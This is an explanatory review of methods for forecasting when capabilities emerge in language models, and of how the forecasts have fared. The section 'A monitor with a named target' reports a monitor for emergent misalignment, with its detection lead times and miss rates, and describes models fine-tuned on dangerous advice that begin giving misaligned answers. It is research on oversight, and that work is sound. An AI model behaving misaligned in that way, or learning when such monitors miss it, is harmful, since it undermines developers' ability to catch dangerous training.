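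The probe is trained on an early checkpoint but reads the internal signals of the later one, so the later checkpoint has to exist before the probe can be used. The test takes about three minutes instead of 47. The probe ranks questions better than it estimates overall accuracy. When Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding noise to its weights, the average score fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe's estimate fell only from 52% to 46%. A probe might underestimate a sudden gain in the same way. And if the early model never succeeds at a task, the probe has no successes on that task to learn from.

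### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | How far the test reached | Target model in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | A model that has already crossed the threshold, with the same data and tokens | No further than the lowest loss observed | Already trained |
| Fine-tuning | Examples of the task, and models that can learn it from them | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Already trained, except for the unchecked APPS forecast |
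| PassUntil | A task that a model can't pass by guessing, and up to 100,000 attempts per question | About 2.6 times the compute | Already trained, though the forecast used none of its results |
| Observational scaling | Dozens of public models, and the target's scores on standard tests | Up to 75 times the compute | 20 models came out after the curves, but the predictions used their scores |
| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions, and earlier checkpoints | 18 times the training for accuracy, given the proxy, and 4 times for the proxy | Already trained |
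| Checkpoint probe | Graded answers from an early checkpoint, and the later checkpoint's internal signals | No advance warning | Already trained |

The methods that predict furthest ahead use more information about the target or start from abilities that are already improving. Only fine-tuning has predicted a threshold from models that all scored near chance, and it needed models trained with at least a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. Developers have reported forecasts over much longer ranges, but for abilities that their smaller models already had.

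A fourfold range would still let a developer test for a dangerous ability, and prepare safeguards, before a run that uses four times as much compute. But if the next model will use ten times as much, a forecast that the ability won't appear within a fourfold increase is little help in predicting whether the finished model will have it. The developer would have to fine-tune checkpoints again during the run.

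None of these experiments measures how often a method predicts an ability that doesn't arrive. Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which the larger models had already improved, and the observational study chose tasks already known to be emergent. Wei and colleagues point out that even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models failed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks. Researchers could test forecasts on such tasks, counting a false alarm when a method predicts that the ability will appear by a model size that still fails.

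The forecasts also rely on one training run at each model size, so a fitted curve may partly reflect chance differences between random seeds. Repeating the fine-tuning experiment on the ten-seed Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues tested would show how much the predicted threshold varies between seeds.

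## How have forecasts for the largest models fared?

A forecast for a large model is most convincing when the developer makes it before seeing any of that model's results. Few published forecasts meet this standard. The best known are OpenAI's for GPT-4, which used far smaller models to predict its loss and its success at some programming problems. These forecasts were mostly accurate, but the smaller models could already solve those problems occasionally. Researchers fitted most other published curves to results they already had. The observational curves from May 2024 did predict the performance of later models, but only by using those models' own test scores.

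### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts. For the first, OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted their final loss with

$$L(C) = aC^b + c.$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $b$ is negative, and $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any results from that run. OpenAI describes the forecast as highly accurate but gives no error figure or interval.

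The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then fitted

$$-\text{mean}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, where $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. This is the same kind of law that PassUntil uses, with compute in place of model size. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, using only information available before it started. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate and most of the others were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

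The method only works if every small model solves every problem at least once in a large number of attempts, so it can't predict when a model will gain an ability that the smaller ones completely lack. It also predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, while most people want to know the average pass rate itself. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 30%.

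OpenAI also gives an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model is told how a bet turned out and must judge whether it was worth taking. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a decline.

### Two steps for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the score of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Meta first fitted a line relating training compute to the log-likelihood of the correct answers, using models trained with up to $10^{22}$ operations. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that log-likelihood to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models to extend the curve to stronger performance.

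The two fits together predicted the large model's accuracy from its compute, which was about 3,800 times that of the largest model in the first step. The prediction was slightly too low. Meta published it along with the finished model, so it is weaker evidence of an advance forecast than OpenAI's registered predictions.

The second step assumes that a given likelihood of the correct answer always corresponds to about the same accuracy. This assumption can fail because accuracy also depends on the likelihoods of the wrong answers.

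### The probability of wrong answers

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a multiple-choice score comes from a model's probabilities. A language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, including ones that aren't among the options. The scorer therefore calculates the correct answer's share of the probability on the available options:

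$$\text{share} = \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The model's answer is the option with the largest share. It scores 1 if that option is correct and 0 if not.

In this invented example, each model uses ten times as much compute as the one before, and the question has four options.

| Model | Correct answer | Strongest wrong answer | Each other wrong answer | Correct answer's share | Score |
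|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% | 1 |
| Medium | 4% | 6% | 1% | 33% | 0 |
| Large | 8% | 5% | 1.5% | 50% | 1 |

The probability of the correct answer doubles with each model, so a forecaster would reasonably expect 16% for the next one. But that model will get the question right only if every wrong answer stays below 16%, and the trend in the correct answer's probability doesn't show whether they will. Plausible wrong answers can gain probability too. A model that learns that the answer is a metal may raise the probability of both "copper" and "iron".

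Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely results on each question tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. The correct answer's share of the probability assigned to the answer choices had a correlation that high for only 40% of questions, and accuracy tracked compute less closely still. The Brier score is continuous but did no better than the share. A smoother metric can remove the jump in multi-digit addition, but it doesn't solve this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that forecasters might also be able to fit scaling laws for the wrong answers.

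These findings don't contradict Meta's success on the same benchmark, because Meta predicted an average over many questions, and some of the ups and downs on individual questions cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite a finding by Gadre and colleagues that averages over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends than single tasks do. Averages are useful for tracking general progress, but less useful to someone worried about one particular ability.

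### How often do the trends hold?

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lourie and others in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. On other tasks, performance can jump, get worse as models grow, or get worse and then recover. If only 39% of tasks scale reliably, a forecaster who simply extends a benchmark curve would be wrong most of the time.

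Even forecasts of loss have misled developers. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than training data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate, so developers had trained many large models on too little data. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that mainly affect small models, such as how long to warm up the learning rate.

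Lourie and colleagues argue that small models seem unreliable for predicting larger ones mostly because researchers don't tune their *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate, thoroughly enough. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. With 4 configurations at each size, they saw no law. With 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably, and with 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly. The extrapolation became accurate only with 256.

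Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore all miss that range 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% for the larger one. If small models are further from their best possible loss than large ones, the fitted curve will tend to fall too steeply and predict too low a loss for a large model.

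A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one graphics processor, so researchers can tune it thoroughly. But Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors still compound when forecasters extend the curve. They also used their experiments to predict loss, and a forecaster needs further evidence to predict abilities from it.

### The break in OpenAI's loss trend

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models (models before reinforcement learning), going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers use this measure, also called *log-perplexity*, to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.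 A model with a loss of 0.91 typically gives the correct token a probability of 40%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

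The break greatly changes any date calculated from the trend. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in 2.7 years at the old rate, but in less than five months at the new one.

Nobody knows how long the new rate will last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the fall was a one-time catch-up, and forecasts that extend the steep line would be too early. If the fall came from faster research instead, the new rate would be more likely to last. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a plot of the same losses against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger runs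 from that of better methods.

The break could also partly reflect how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage takes 250 tokens under the old system and 240 under the new one. If a model predicted the whole passage equally well under both, its loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.95. That rise would hide almost two years of progress at the old rate, so the flat part of the curve could be steeper than it looks. Mowshowitz doubts that the overall shape is an artefact, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data.

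### When loss and ability separate

If abilities depended only on pre-training loss, they should have improved faster in 2026, as the loss did. Techkoll reports that neither of two broad capability indices, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, shows such an acceleration. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning for longer. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, which could explain why the indices kept rising before 2026, when loss was nearly flat.

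OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who had correctly predicted o3's loss and used GPT-4o to translate it into a capability score would have predicted a score 22 points too low. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) explains that pre-training loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of pre-training but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

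This matters for safety because Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based on loss and other measures, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss alone would not protect against a dangerous ability that appeared before the loss fell to the limit. Lorica points out that such a limit would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which could produce the ability without lowering the loss.

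OpenAI made its forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but didn't name an ability or a test, so nobody can score the forecast under Howe's rules. The observation about mathematics at 0.76 came after the results. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models.

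### Forecasts that depend on compute

OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from compute because the smaller models it extrapolated from used the same training methods. A forecast that an ability will appear at a certain amount of compute becomes outdated as methods improve. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but considers these estimates very uncertain.

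To include this progress, forecasters use *effective compute*, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If compute grows by a factor $r$ each year and efficiency by a factor $g$, effective compute grows by a factor $F$ in

$$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln(rg)}$$

years. Suppose that an ability needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model and that developers use four times as much compute each year.

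| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the ability appears |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 years |
| 3 times | 2.8 years |
| 10 times | 1.9 years |

A forecast can fail suddenly if one developer finds a much better training method. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. A forecast calibrated on DeepSeek's method would have predicted this performance only for a run with about 50 times as much compute.

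Forecasting from loss instead of compute avoids part of this problem, but a loss threshold holds only for models trained on the same data, and better data may be the main source of gains in training efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. They caution that data quality may matter less in larger models.

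A developer can repeat the small runs whenever the method changes, but small runs may underestimate the benefit of a new method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language model. Transformers were about 6 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ operations and 28 times at $10^{17}$, and the researchers extrapolate to about 91 times at the scale where developers first used transformers. A forecaster who assumed the advantage at $10^{15}$ operations was constant would have underestimated it at that larger scale by a factor of about 15.

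## Can a transition be anticipated when no one has named the capability?

Nobody has shown that a transition can be anticipated when no one has named the capability. Researchers can often tell that a network is reorganising, and sometimes work out afterwards what it was learning. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, finds that nearly all the evidence for early warnings comes from looking back at finished training runs.

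Nearly every forecast described so far relied on a test for a particular ability. Researchers used the test to date the event, find a precursor and count false alarms. Without a test, it is hard to show that an alarm at step 4,000 was false, because anyone who searches the rest of the run will probably find some change to match it.

Noticing a change, identifying it and forecasting it are separate aims. A developer who only notices that something is changing can save extra checkpoints and run more tests. Identifying the change shows which tests to run, and forecasting it gives time to prepare safeguards. Two signals that don't require a capability test have done badly. Critical slowing down often fails to distinguish systems about to tip from those that aren't, and Howe's label-free probe mostly detected changes in the training recipe.

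### How flat the loss is around the weights

The *local learning coefficient*, or LLC, measures how freely a network's weights can change without raising its loss. Take the region of nearby weights where the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. If the loss depends on a single weight as $w^2$, the region is $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ wide, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If it depends on the weight as $w^4$, which is flatter near the minimum, $\lambda$ is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. A low LLC therefore means that the network is simpler than its number of weights suggests.

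Researchers estimate the LLC by letting the weights wander randomly near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average. This takes training data but no test of any ability. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used it to divide training runs into stages, with a boundary wherever the LLC briefly levelled off. They then looked for changes within each stage. These are the stages for a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights:

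| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use word positions and learned common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model got better at using earlier text |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

In another run, a small transformer learned to fit a straight-line rule to examples in its input. This run also had five stages. The model first learned to predict without the examples and then to use them. In the third and fourth stages, it got worse at using them when the inputs were unusually large. Hoogland and colleagues again found no significant change in the fifth.

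The LLC seems to shift during these changes rather than before them. The boundary at step 6,500 did come 2,000 steps before induction heads began to form, but the boundary at step 17,000 met the same criterion and the researchers found no change after it. Hoogland and colleagues located boundaries by smoothing the LLC curve and finding where its slope was close to zero, which is hard to do during a run. The direction of the curve also doesn't show what is changing. The LLC fell both while the language model was forming previous-token heads and while the other model was becoming less robust.

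The theory behind the LLC does predict sudden changes, though not at particular training steps. In Bayesian statistics, the preferred solution after seeing $n$ examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is its loss. Suppose a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but an LLC that is 10 higher. The simple solution wins until about 9,100 examples, and then the preference switches. Hoogland and colleagues note that the general connection between this process and ordinary training is still not understood.

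In grokking, the formula doesn't give even a theoretical switching point, because the memorised and general solutions both have almost zero training loss. The formula therefore favours the one with the lower LLC, whatever the number of examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) uses the LLC only to rank the two solutions, and attributes the timing of the switch to training dynamics.

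### How attention heads respond to each token

*Susceptibilities* can help identify a change because they connect parts of the network to particular predictions. A susceptibility measures how one part, such as an attention head, would respond if a certain token became slightly more common after a certain text. To estimate it, researchers randomly vary the head's weights around their trained values. If the variations that raise the model's overall loss raise its loss on that token even more, the susceptibility is negative, which means the head helps predict the token. A positive susceptibility means the head hinders that prediction.

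Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, applied this to the language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in its context gets 16 numbers. The researchers mapped the tokens at four points in training, placing those with similar numbers close together, and compared the maps.

The map gave no advance warning of induction heads. Tokens that an induction head would predict were still mixed with the others on the map at step 9,000, when these heads had already begun to form. They had clearly separated by step 17,500. The average susceptibility of these tokens began to rise much earlier, at about step 2,000, but calculating that average requires knowing which tokens involve induction.

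By step 9,000, the maps also showed something nobody had been looking for, a separate group of spaces and line breaks that came after other spaces. The model seems to have developed a way of counting spaces. This is a real discovery of an unnamed skill, although the group was easy to spot because the researchers had already coloured spacing tokens as one of eight categories. They did not measure when the model became able to count spaces, so there is no event time from which to calculate a lead time.

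### Hidden breakthroughs in a smooth loss curve

The total loss can hide abrupt changes because they happen at different times. When Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 parity tasks, the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task. Measuring the loss on each example separately reveals some of these changes, but one example can also depend on several skills that the network learns at different times.

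*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore also splits the loss by direction of movement in the weights. Its method, POLCA, first finds directions in which the loss has the highest curvature. For each short stretch of training, it then estimates how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each example. To a first approximation, this change is the slope of the example's loss along the direction times the distance moved. Finally, it groups examples whose losses changed in the same way along the same direction.

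One test of POLCA used a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a one. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of examples involved carrying, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. In 36% of the POLCA groups, the breakthrough came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. Ordinary loss curves revealed no breakthroughs that late.

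In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups often matched points of grammar. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Kangaslahti and colleagues needed human judgement to name the groups, but they didn't have to choose the skills beforehand.

POLCA can't yet forecast transitions, because it uses checkpoints from the whole training run to choose the directions and group the examples. It also keeps only directions along which the average loss had fallen by the end of training, and discards examples whose loss along a direction rose. That makes sense for finding what the network learned, but it removes the false starts a forecaster would need to count false alarms. A sudden fall in loss along one direction also may not be a transition in the model's ability, since changes along other directions can leave the example's total loss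 falling smoothly.

### A fall in dimension before hard tasks

RankMe, the estimate of how many dimensions a network's internal signals effectively use, is still the general measure with the best record of changing before an ability appears. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, its formula is

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\right),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the signals' total strength along the $k$-th direction. If ten directions are equally strong, RankMe is 10.

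The experiments used transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million weights, trained on eight tasks at once. The easy tasks were copying, reversing and sorting tokens, comparing numbers, and parity. The hard ones were addition, multiplication and finding remainders. Each task had three levels of difficulty, and a model counted as having an ability once its accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row.

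RankMe fell early in training and then recovered. Models typically learned the easy tasks during or soon after the fall, so there was often no gap to detect. At the middle level of difficulty, models of every size learned all the hard tasks after RankMe reached its minimum. Across all levels, two of the larger sizes each learned 89% of the hard tasks after the minimum, so the order has exceptions.

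Because RankMe fell at about the same time for every task, the fall can't date each ability. These are the times at which the 25-million-weight model learned the hardest version of five tasks:

| Task | Ability appears (step) |
|---|---|
| Copying | 600 |
| Sorting | 1,500 |
| Remainders | 6,200 |
| Addition | 11,500 |
| Multiplication | 43,500 |

The depth of the fall doesn't help much either. It separated hard tasks from easy ones, but predicted the order of the hard tasks no better than chance.

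RankMe also depends on knowing the task, because the study calculated it from 200 examples of each task. Someone without those examples could calculate it on ordinary text, but in the Pythia models that version fell at the same early point as the versions calculated from task examples. It would give one warning near the start of every run, without identifying any ability.

The 49,000-step gap in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model came from a task of working out an order from several clues. Seven standard benchmarks had shown no gap, so the study screened seven more and chose this task because the model learned it late. RankMe reached its minimum at step 32, but the length of the gap depends on the criterion for having learned the task. Accuracy was only 24% at step 50,000 and reached 50% when training ended at step 143,000. The 49,000 figure is probably based on the probability of the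 correct answer, which the study used to decide when Pythia had gained an ability.

In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, RankMe fell at the same step and to a similar level, but accuracy on the same task never passed 28% and later dropped to 4%. A fall in RankMe therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will gain the ability.

### A monitor with a named target

Forecasting can fail even when researchers know what they are looking for. Nghiem and colleagues had labelled examples of dangerous training runs when they built their monitor for emergent misalignment. Across 24 new dangerous runs, its alarm came before the model crossed the misalignment threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero steps and the mean was 0.4, so the monitor generally detects the transition as it happens rather than predicting it.

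The warning could not have been much longer in these runs, because the internal changes built up over about 60 steps and the checkpoints were ten steps apart. A slower transition might give more notice, but a method without a named capability to look for would also have to find the right signal.

Nghiem and colleagues also measured how much the choice of traits matters. The monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints when it used the seven alignment traits, but 37% when these were replaced with unrelated traits, such as formality and humour. It missed 44% with random directions and 18% with seven directions chosen automatically from the main changes in the models' internal signals.

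The size of the internal change alone did not show whether training had made a model misaligned. The researchers trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In two of the four models, the harmless training moved the internal signals 65% to 72% as far as the dangerous training did, yet misaligned answers stayed below 0.5%. A monitor that only checked for large changes would probably have flagged both kinds of training.

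### Watching hundreds of skills at once

Developers could instead name as many abilities as possible and track them all, as Liu and colleagues did with 91 tasks. But when Liu's team reconstructed the learning curves of combined tasks, they left out tasks whose accuracy hardly changed. Most of these stayed at zero throughout training, and they would have been the best cases for finding false alarms.

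No list of this kind can be complete. Liu and colleagues used 53 simple tasks, which could form 2,756 ordered pairs and about 140,000 ordered triples. Most would be meaningless or useless, but someone would have to decide which to test.

A program could find the skills automatically, as Michaud and colleagues tried to do by grouping gradients. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used susceptibilities to find 510 interpretable groups in a Pythia model with only 14 million parameters. The groups range from words that start sentences to the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions. Half of them matched features that another method had found in a larger Pythia model, which suggests that many of them are real.

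Watching hundreds of skills would produce many false alarms. In an invented example, a developer watches 510 skills, ten of which are about to appear, and an alarm goes off for all ten.

| False-alarm rate per skill | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 29% |
| 1% | 5 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 95% |

Howe's 5% cap on false alarms is reasonable for one skill, but under it most of these alarms would be false. Showing with 95% confidence that one skill's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 blocked runs without an alarm. Each run tests hundreds of skills at once, so researchers could pool the results, but a single disturbance in training could set off many of the alarms together.

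Some false alarms are acceptable if they are easy to check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar argument by Biderman and colleagues about forecasting which training passages a model will memorise. A false alarm wastes a small trial run, while a missed case means training a full model that leaks the passage. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using their monitor to decide when to run more demanding tests. A developer could check 25 false alarms with 25 extra tests, if someone can turn each group of tokens into a test of a useful ability.

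Another problem with discovered skills is that a group forms only after the model has started to treat its members alike, so by the time a program finds a skill, the model has probably learned at least part of it. Developers could get around this by finding skills in a finished model and watching for them in the next one. Gordon and colleagues found that the groups from their small model remained coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so a list of skills from one model could carry over to a larger one. But the list would leave out any ability that only the larger model gains, which is where developers most need a warning.

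Researchers could test all these methods in a blind trial. One team would choose an ability, write a test for it, and train some networks that can learn it and others that can't. A second team would receive the checkpoints in order, without being told the ability, and would have to raise an alarm, describe what was coming and predict when it would appear. The first team could then use its test to score the alarms by lead time, accuracy and false-alarm rate.
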